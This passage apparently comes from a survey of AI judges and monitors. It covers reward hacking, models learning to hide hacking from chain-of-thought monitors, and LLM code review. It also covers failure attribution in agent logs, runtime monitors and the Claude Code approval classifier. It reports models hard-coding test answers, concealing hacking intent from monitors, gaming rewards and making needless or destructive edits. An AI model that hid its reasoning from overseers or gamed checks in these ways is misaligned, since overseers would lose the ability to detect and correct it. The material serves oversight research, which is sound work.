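Training on a judge's verdict rewards whatever the judge accepts. A model that learns from a PRM may score higher because it has stopped making errors, or because it has learned to write errors that the PRM misses, such as the unsupported assumptions that Tiwari and colleagues got past one scorer.

The danger is greater when the judge looks for misconduct. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, a behavior called reward hacking. A model might write code that simply returns the expected answers to the known tests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that models often state such plans in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". Reasoning like this is useful to a monitor, but it is also tempting to penalize.

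*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning against training a model to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a model trained this way can learn to keep hacking without stating its intention in its reasoning. The monitor then stops flagging the hacking, so an overseer gets no warning that it continues.

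Google came across the same effect by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run that did not feed into any released model. Over the course of training:

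- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change, though this comparison rests on one small run of each kind.

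### Is step-level judging to blame?

The harm doesn't require a judge that scores individual steps. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with a monitor that read the prompt and the whole chain of thought and gave a single verdict, hacking or not. The model earned extra reward when the verdict was favorable. There were three tasks, each with a built-in shortcut:

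- In programming, code could pass by handling only the two tests the model had seen. A third, hidden test exposed this.
- In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- In translating theorems into Lean, a statement passed if it compiled, even if it said nothing about the original theorem.

The monitor's reward made the reasoning more misleading in all three tasks. On the programming task, the model hacked less for about 400 training steps, then resumed hacking once it had learned to write reasoning the monitor accepted. In mathematics, it seemed to work through problems honestly and then gave negative answers.

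On the mathematics and Lean tasks, even training on the task reward alone made the monitor much less accurate, and adding the monitor's reward made the decline worse. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore does not fully protect against this decline. Korbak and colleagues describe other ways that training can weaken monitoring indirectly. Training a model's answers to look good can affect its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. And if developers use a monitor to find and remove shortcuts from one training run after another, the shortcuts that remain will be those the monitor missed.

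The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary training because Anwar and colleagues first taught the programming model to hack from examples, and hinted at the shortcut in the mathematics prompt. Their monitor also couldn't see the final output. A whole-trajectory judge would have seen the negative answer and could have noticed that it didn't follow from the reasoning. The deception they observed may be harder to learn against such a judge.

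They also prove a limit that applies to any judge of the reasoning, whether it reads the steps separately or together. Let I be the information (in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms) that the reasoning gives about whether the output is a hack, beyond what the prompt gives. Reading the reasoning can then raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most:

√(2 × I)

For example, if I = 0.005, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. Once training has removed the evidence from the reasoning, checking each step more carefully can't recover it.

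Their remedy is a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the extra reward depends on this quantity:

ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability after each of the 16 reasonings)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the value is ln 4, or about 1.4. If honest-looking reasoning is unrelated to the hack that follows it, the two probabilities are about equal and the value is near zero. With this term added, the programming model unlearned its hacking, the mathematics model never started hacking, and the Lean model hacked less. The monitor's verdict still counted towards the reward in all three cases.

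Models could try to exploit this reward too, for instance by copying the answer into the reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues explained the formula to a 120-billion-parameter model during training, the share of records with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 26%, though a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%. Invalid reasoning can also earn the reward if it is connected to the output. The pupil's cancelled sixes would score well because they lead to 1/4.

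The problem in these experiments comes from rewarding any judgment of the reasoning that a model can satisfy by changing what it writes. Step-level penalties could still be worse than penalties on the whole record, because they would show the model more precisely which sentence to leave out. None of the experiments compares the two. How much this matters depends on what the sentence does. Dropping a false deduction from a proof leaves a gap that a judge can notice, but the remaining steps may still make sense if the model drops "Let's hack".

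That difference is a reason to treat the two uses of step rewards separately. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning process might make models reason more safely, and that a large gain in alignment could justify making monitors slightly less effective. Rewarding valid mathematical steps looks much easier to defend than penalizing admissions of misconduct. Google cites its accidental run as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

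## Code review and bugs in a single change

Before a change goes into a shared program, someone other than its author usually checks it for bugs. Language models now do much of this work, often on code that another model wrote. The reviewer may have to find one bad line among hundreds, and has to decide how much of the surrounding program to read.

### From one line to the whole repository

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which has a description and a diff (the list of lines to remove and add). A reviewer can look at one line, a block of changed lines, the function that contains them, the whole change, or the change together with the rest of the repository. The system in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), for example, gives the model the changed lines and the function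 that contains them.

Suppose a library lets members borrow up to five books at a time. A pull request changes one comparison in the function `must_refuse(loans)` from `loans > 5` to `loans >= 5`.

| What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| The line | `return loans >= 5` is valid code |
| The block | `>` has become `>=` |
| The function | It seems to refuse members who already have five books, which is the library's rule |
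| The whole change | The description says "Refuse new loans at the limit of five" |
| The change and the repository | The lending desk calls `must_refuse(member.loans + 1)`, which already counts the new book |

When a member with four books asks for a fifth, the function now receives 5 and refuses, so the limit has dropped to four and the original comparison was right. If the lending desk had passed `member.loans` without adding 1, the new comparison would be right. Even a careful reviewer can't tell from the diff alone which comparison is right, because that depends on the library's rule and on a line that the change doesn't touch.

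### Inserted bugs and invented ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI ran an influential early test of model-written code review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review short Python programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads the question and the whole answer, then quotes the passages it flags and comments on each.

Most of the new critic's training used planted bugs. Contractors edited a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had found it in review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the new critic was trained on those ratings. Raters agreed about critiques more often when they had a known bug to refer to.

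McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that a person had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find. On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more than experienced contractors, who took about 50 minutes per review. The paper shows these catch rates only in a chart. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

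The models also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than the contractors did. One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, which would also allow files in a folder called `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT caught this, but in the same critique it overstated the seriousness of other points, such as the function opening files only for reading.

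Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false claims. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favors longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, and their reviews were about as complete.

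The team also trained models to give a single verdict on whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Commenting on particular passages may therefore expose errors that a single verdict on the whole program misses. The comparison isn't a fair test of that idea, because the two kinds of model were trained differently and the 54% figure doesn't account for false complaints.

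CriticGPT reviewed short programs, so it never had to search a repository. OpenAI's post about the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says the work covered only errors that a reviewer can point to in one place.

### Known bugs in real projects

Later tests use bugs from real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from public repositories, each with a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had reported the bug before the project accepted the change, and in the other half, someone found it afterwards.

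An agent received the repository, the diff and the description, without being told that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The table averages the two halves of the set.

| Reviewer | Known bug is the first finding | Known bug is in the first five | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |
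| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | 2.9 |

The catch rate rose by 24 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, over about five months, when the first five findings count, but by only 6 points when only the first finding counts. Much of the improvement seems to come from longer lists. Each task has one known bug, so about five of Opus 5's six findings per task concern something else. These might be real but unnoticed bugs, quibbles, or mistakes. Yang and colleagues didn't check them, so they report no false-alarm rate.

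Bugs visible in the diff were easier to catch. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of catching them were 2.6 times as high as for bugs that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running the program. If a reviewer caught half of the bugs that needed this wider evidence, it would catch about 72% of the visible ones. The agents did worse on another 800 tasks from two large company repositories, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public set. The smaller share of visible bugs accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

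The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described its intended behavior. The description in the library example could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

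Large changes are harder to review. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and found that the F1 score was 15 times lower on large diffs than on small ones. Yang and colleagues also found that larger diffs lowered the chance of catching a bug, and recommend splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests.

Splitting the review itself among agents helped less. When GPT-5.6 Sol could assign parts of the investigation to other agents, its catch rate within the first five findings rose from 49% to 55% for bugs found after acceptance, but fell from 66% to 62% for bugs found before. The average gain was about one percentage point, at more than three times the cost. Asking one agent for a more comprehensive list gained about five points at slightly lower cost, but the same request did almost nothing for Opus 5, which already wrote long lists.

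### When more context helps

All the agents in that benchmark could read the repository, so it doesn't compare narrow and wide views directly. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) makes that comparison and reports that extra context makes reviews worse. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, each in three versions. The first contained the diff and a short summary, the second added information about related code, and the third also added outlines of the tests.

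With the diff alone, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Every model scored lower overall with the fullest version than with the diff alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale that rewards correct findings and penalizes invented ones. Averaged over the three versions, the share of comments that were fabricated ranged from 19% to 42% across models. Kumar calls this share a false positive rate, but it doesn't measure how often a model would object to a sound change.

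Kumar concludes that the models can't keep their attention on the changed lines when other code surrounds them. Another possible cause is that, under the length limits, the added context pushed out part of the change under review. The fullest version had about 2,500 tokens and the diff-only version about 2,000, and the program that assembled the text aimed to give the diff 40% of the space. If it met that target in the fullest version, the models saw only about 1,000 tokens of changed code.

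OpenAI got the opposite result when it let the reviewer search the repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) compared GPT-5 with these tools to GPT-5 reading only the diff. People who assessed the reviews found that the version with tools caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The paper gives the results in charts without exact figures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading more code from that of running it.

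The two results are compatible if the effect of context depends on its relevance. A reviewer of the library change needs one line from the lending desk's code, and can find it by searching for `must_refuse`. A fixed selection of nearby code may omit that line and include a lot of useless code. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a search program supplied irrelevant code in advance, and argues for agents that look up context as they need it. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT's comments rarely matched those of human reviewers, and giving it the files that the changed code imports did not resolve the mismatch.

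The value of context also depends on what the reviewer has to report. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) compared a model's reviews when it saw only the changed block with its reviews when it also saw neighboring code and similar changes. The added context raised the score by 3.76 points when the model had to list all the issues and by 1.16 points when it had to name only the main one.

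### Objections to sound changes

Measuring false alarms requires changes known to be sound. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) includes five such changes, which coding agents had to "review and fix". Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 16 of its 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents also had a report from an automatic rule checker that found nothing to correct, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

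Five pull requests are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and an instruction to fix a change implies that something is wrong with it. Judges that had to name the first error in a proof may have been influenced by the wording of the request in a similar way. Still, an agent that edits whatever it reviews can do more harm than one that only comments, because its false alarms become changes to working code.

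OpenAI chose to accept some missed bugs in its deployed reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10 in needless work and lost trust. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the comment points out a typing error and fixing it saves only 2 minutes, the programmer loses 3 minutes even when the comment is certainly right. (These costs are invented.)

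When a reviewer's verdicts train a model, however, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching errors and accept an over-sensitive reviewer. They note that a reviewer used in training can have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed one often has to guess what the programmer wanted. They therefore advise against using one reviewer for both training and deployment.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 outside ones a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, or 46% when the pull request was written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures don't measure how often the comments were right, since an author may accept a pointless suggestion or ignore a good one. They also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

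In a separate test on known bugs from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer caught a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may share misconceptions. The test can't show whether this caused the difference, because the two sets contained different bugs.

### A judge that shares the mistake

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a judge that praised a faulty line of code. The task was to merge closed intervals that overlap or touch, so the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 should become one interval from 1 to 3. The faulty code used the condition `current_start <= last_end + 1`, which also merges 1 to 2 with 3 to 4, although there is a gap between 2 and 3. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, quoted the condition, noted that it merged those two intervals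 and gave the code full marks for doing so.

The code came from a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions in each of twelve rounds. Half of each solution's score came from tests and half from the judge, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of tests that the search never used.

A different unit of review would not have helped, because the judge had the task and the complete function and had already identified the decisive line. Its idea of "touching" was wrong, so a closer look at that line would probably have confirmed its verdict.

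Gozel then tried commit-first judging, where the judge writes its own solution before seeing any others and accepts only solutions that match. The number of faulty solutions with high scores fell to zero in both runs. On another task, parsing durations written as text, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task accepted badly formed text, so the search could score well by making the same mistake.

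The success on the interval task may have been partly luck. In a separate check, Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three attempts, and the method could have failed if the judge had committed to one of its wrong solutions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times. As an ordinary judge, without committing to a solution first, Haiku gave high scores to only 4 faulty solutions among the 96 in the search. Neither model ever solved the time task. Before relying on a judge, an overseer can check whether it can solve the task for a few pence, if there are trustworthy tests to mark the answers.

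The experiment covers only four small tasks, and the generator wrote correct code from the start on two of them. It shows that a judge can locate a bug and still approve the code, but not how often that happens in ordinary review. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

### What tests add and what they miss

A test is an outcome judgment because it runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can catch a bug that every reader of the code missed, but only if the input triggers the bug and the expected result is right.

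Tests of the library's lending desk with members who have no books or seven books would pass with either comparison. Only a member with exactly four books would get a different answer. A test of the function alone could even pass the faulty version and fail the original, if the author of the change wrote it to expect `must_refuse(5)` to refuse.

The tests that guided Gozel's search included intervals that share an endpoint, which the right and wrong solutions both merge, but no input on which the two solutions differ. Randomly generated inputs in a separate set of tests exposed the bug immediately. Gozel found a gap in this second set by running it on sixteen deliberately broken programs. One program rearranged its caller's list, and the test for this behavior missed it because the list in the test was already in order.

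A reviewer that can run code can also design a test to check a particular suspicion. The agents that Yang and colleagues studied rarely did this, and they ran something in only 8% of their turns. In one review of yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 found a bug that other models missed. It fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed code, and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

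A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which line caused it. After a failure, *TraceCoder* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has one agent insert statements that print intermediate values, a second read the output to find the cause, and a third repair the code. This raised the share of programs that passed their tests by up to 34% relative to earlier repair methods. The evaluation checked only whether the tests passed, so a repaired program could still contain bugs that the tests didn't cover.

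## Agent logs and monitors in use

An agent's log records its messages, the commands it ran, their results and often its reasoning. Developers read these logs after a failure to find the step that caused it. Overseers also want to catch a harmful action while the agent is still working, when the log is incomplete and they may have only seconds to decide.

### Finding the decisive error

In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a model that read the whole record nearly always named the faulty step, but those runs had only six steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested models on more realistic logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents that take turns to act. A program assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, none of which has more than ten steps. The other 58 runs, which have up to 130 steps,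 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with separate agents for planning, browsing the web and reading files.

The judge has to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones to match, would make the run succeed. When several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

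The definition is meant to exclude early mistakes that did no lasting harm, which first-error location would count. Taken literally, it still includes them. If correcting a mistake also makes every later step correct, then fixing any mistake rescues the run, so the first one always qualifies. In practice, three experts read the logs and chose the mistake they thought had led to the failure. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

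Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures:

- All at once: the model reads the complete log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and says whether the newest one is a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and continues until one step remains.

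The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it also had the right answer to the team's task.

| Procedure | Agent, program-built teams | Step, program-built teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

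Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for finding the agent but the least accurate for finding the step. On the short runs, it named the right step less often than a random guess would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to retrieve a detail from a long text, but that is a weaker explanation for runs of ten steps or fewer. On the long runs, whole-log reading often found roughly the right part of the log but named the wrong step. It came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading.

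A judge that reads step by step stops at the first step it flags as an error, so an early false alarm makes it miss the real error and usually blame the wrong agent. Without the correct answer to the task, its accuracy on the short runs fell to 15.3% for identifying the step and 26.0% for identifying the agent, both below chance.

A hybrid procedure used the whole-log reading to name an agent, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. On the hand-built team's runs, it found the step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone (averaged over tests with and without the right answer), a difference of two or three runs. The hybrid used about 149,000 tokens per run, nearly nine times as many as one whole-log reading. This is also more than the two procedures used separately, even though the hybrid had fewer steps to check.

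Every run in Who&When failed, and the judge was told so. The benchmark therefore measures how well a judge locates the cause of a known failure, but not its false-alarm rate on successful runs. The verdicts were more useful in aggregate than individually. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of the hand-built team's failures, which would help a developer decide what to fix first.

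### Newer models on the same logs

In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models found the right step in 27.7% of the short runs and 13.5% of the long ones when they read step by step, and in 20.8% of the short runs and 3.7% of the long ones when they read the whole log. One model, Qwen3-235B, did better with the whole log on the short runs.

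Their own method combines the two approaches. A model first reads the whole log, lists suspicious steps and links each one to the steps it depends on. It then starts from the step most likely to be at fault and follows the links, estimating how the final answer would change if the steps up to that point were correct. This raised the averages to 44.8% and 20.7%. The model predicts the corrected runs without carrying them out, and it needs the correct answer to the task. Most of the improvement came from listing and linking the steps, which took about 32 seconds per log. Following the links increased the total time to 300 seconds and added less than three percentage points.

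By October 2026 the scores had risen much further. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, apparently with step-by-step reading. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The percentages for long runs imply that the recent models found 7 to 11 of 28 errors, while the best of the much smaller models found 3, though Zheng, Wu and colleagues call this advantage modest. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so some of the gain could come from its labels appearing in the models' training data.

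Zheng, Wu and colleagues also studied seven small models using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, trained to pick out the failing step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found 48% of the errors in short runs, while the model identified at most 14%, whichever prompt was used. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about errors than their answers show. However, the probe learned from labeled logs in the same benchmark and the prompted model had no such training, so part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned about typical failures.

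### When several steps could take the blame

In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. At step 8 the web-browsing agent returned an incomplete description of the language. At step 9 the planning agent passed the description on without checking it. At step 12 another agent made up a solution from it, and the team gave the wrong answer. The benchmark labels step 12 as the cause of the failure, but a developer could reasonably start with step 8 or 9.

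In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. One expert, for example, faulted an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considered either order acceptable.

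A judge that names a defensible step can therefore score zero on a benchmark that accepts only one step. For their own test, In and colleagues ran each model three times on the whole log and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score that is highest when the steps with the most expert support come first. On the hand-built team's logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, and a random ranking scored 0.13. Running three different models once each did better than running any one of them three times, with a best score of 0.50.

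The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models' limitations, caused the poor results. Its experiments don't establish this, because they used newer models, repeated readings and a more forgiving measure. A score of 0.44 also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Still, not every wrong answer on Who&When should be treated as a missed error.

### What a monitor can see in time

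Suppose an agent has to free up space on a shared drive. At step 3 it reads in a note that the folder `archive` holds the only copy of some customer records. At step 40 it decides to delete `archive`. A monitor could read this log in several ways.

| Way of reading | What the monitor sees at step 40 | Can it save the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | The request and the command to delete `archive` | Yes, if it knows what the folder contains |
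| Windows with carried notes | Steps 36 to 40, and its notes on the earlier ones | Only if it reads the window before the command runs and its notes mention the records |
| Summaries of segments | "Read project notes", "listed large folders", "deleted old files" | No, but it can help someone find the cause |
| Full transcript after the run | Everything, including the note at step 3 | No, unless a backup exists |

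A check before each action can stop that action, but the judge may not yet have the fact needed to decide. The full transcript contains that fact, but it is available only after the action has been taken, and the judge may overlook one line among thousands. Summaries and notes carried forward between steps make long logs manageable, but whoever writes them has to guess which details will matter later. Many systems combine these methods, for example by letting a judge open the original log when a summary looks suspicious.

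### Interrupting a programming agent

A monitor that interrupts an agent with bad advice can make things worse. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose adviser, a second language model, reviewed its recent steps after every fifth step. At step 10 the agent opened the file with the bug. The adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. After step 15 the adviser suggested a repair, but the agent had already decided to stop, and it submitted its work without fixing the bug.

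Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to decide when to intervene. When the agent proposes an action, a program checks the log for ten patterns before the action runs. It blocks the action if the agent is repeating steps without making progress or skipping an essential stage, such as testing a repair before submission. For milder problems, such as a long search, it lets the action run and adds advice. The advice is either a standard message or a suggestion from a language model that reads the previous advice and the steps taken since.

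The table shows the share of problems solved in one set of hard programming problems from real projects. The "new plan" column is for SAGE, an earlier method in which a model reviews the complete run and writes a new plan before the agent starts again.

| Agent's model | No monitor | New plan after the run | Advice every five steps | Standard message when a rule fires | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
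| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 18.9% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Reviewing the complete run lowered the success rate for two of the three models. The reviewer wasn't told whether the run had succeeded, so it could replace a good plan with a bad one. In one case, it sent an agent looking for a nonexistent file on a task the agent had originally solved.

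The agent succeeded 2 to 5 percentage points more often with LivePlan than with regular advice. These results don't give the rules' catch rate or false-alarm rate. The rules also check only for patterns in the agent's actions and reasoning, such as repetition or a skipped stage. An agent that finds a file, edits it and runs a test in the expected order will pass them even if its repair is wrong.

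### Judging from a summary

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system that arranges programming agents' logs as trees to make them easier to search. Steps that only look at files stay together under one node, and a step that changes something starts a new branch. Each node has a short summary of what the agent intended and what happened. A model uses the tree to choose where to look, then names the stage where the run went wrong and the faulty steps within it.

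Three models had an ordinary F1 of 46% to 48% for naming the faulty steps when they used the full system, compared with 16% to 19% when they used the raw logs. Adding the tree accounted for the largest part of this improvement, about 18 points. The full system also used about half as many tokens. Even with the full system, more than half of the steps GPT-5 named were not faulty according to the labels.

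These labels may be more consistent than those for mixed teams of agents. Annotators worked backward from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem, until they reached a step with no faulty predecessor. Two people separately labeled a sample, and their agreement on the critical step was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A shared rule for tracing blame evidently helps people agree, though it may also lead them to overlook other reasonable explanations.

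An organization may also want to check old logs against a new rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model read each log once and write a ledger, a factual account of every action with its recipients, amounts and results. This model was not given the rules that would be checked later. A second model then checked each rule using only the ledger.

The study used 900 logs and the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 for both jobs. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a log that breaks a rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading the full log on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the others.

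Among rules that combine several facts, the ledger improved accuracy most on a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Accuracy was 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full log. To apply this rule, the judge has to compare every recipient with the user's messages, which may be far apart in a log of 28,000 tokens. Adding the full record of actions back to the ledger lowered accuracy on this group of rules from 0.78 to 0.69, so the extra material seems to have distracted the judge.

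For a single check, writing the ledger takes slightly more tokens than rereading the log. For eight separate checks of a log from SHADE-Arena, one of the benchmarks, the ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens in total and rereading took 240,000. The ledger may help mainly because it lists the actions. When the judge with the full log had to list the relevant actions before deciding, its disadvantage was no longer significant, but it had to repeat the listing for every rule.

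The ledgers failed when they left out something that a rule depended on:

- In tasks where the agent operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. Accuracy was 0.77 with the ledger and 0.90 with the full log.
- On two rules about private information and unrequested transactions, which depend on what messages said, the ledger did worse by 0.13.
- In a set of telephone support tasks, customers could act too. Some ledgers didn't record who had done what, so the judge blamed agents for customers' actions.
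- A ledger with fixed sections once reduced ten purchases to a single line without the amounts, which made it useless for checking a spending limit.

A fact missing from the ledger is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original logs.

### A judge whose objections went nowhere

A monitor can detect a problem without anyone finding out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They tested it with simulated conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. A language model scored each conversation on whether the agent identified the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies, and could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate determined whether the conversation passed.

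People reviewed the same conversations in full. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had flagged.

In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described problems with the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice". The gate ignored the scores and notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or did not pass a fixed technical check.

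The zero catch rate therefore describes the gate and doesn't show that a language model cannot detect these defects, although the paper also argues that the judge tends to miss problems that span several messages. Connecting the judge's notes to the gate might raise many false alarms. Two people who labeled a sample of 80 conversations found defects in 15 and 9 of them (19% and 11%), whereas the judge had written notes on 57% of conversations. Unless the samples differ greatly or the people missed many defects, many of the notes must be mistaken. The paper doesn't report how many were correct.

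The two people disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one person had missed a real defect. Some of the disagreement among the experts who marked failed agent runs may also come from oversights rather than different views of what went wrong.

### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user to approve each potentially risky command. It also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. It returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

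People are poor at this kind of step-level judgment when they have to do it all day. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people give plans more thought, though it doesn't prove that they judge plans more accurately, since they may reject plans for reasons of taste.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a programming session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more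 careful.

gu-log (2026) lists error rates that Anthropic published for the classifier in March 2026. They cover a first stage alone and the full system.

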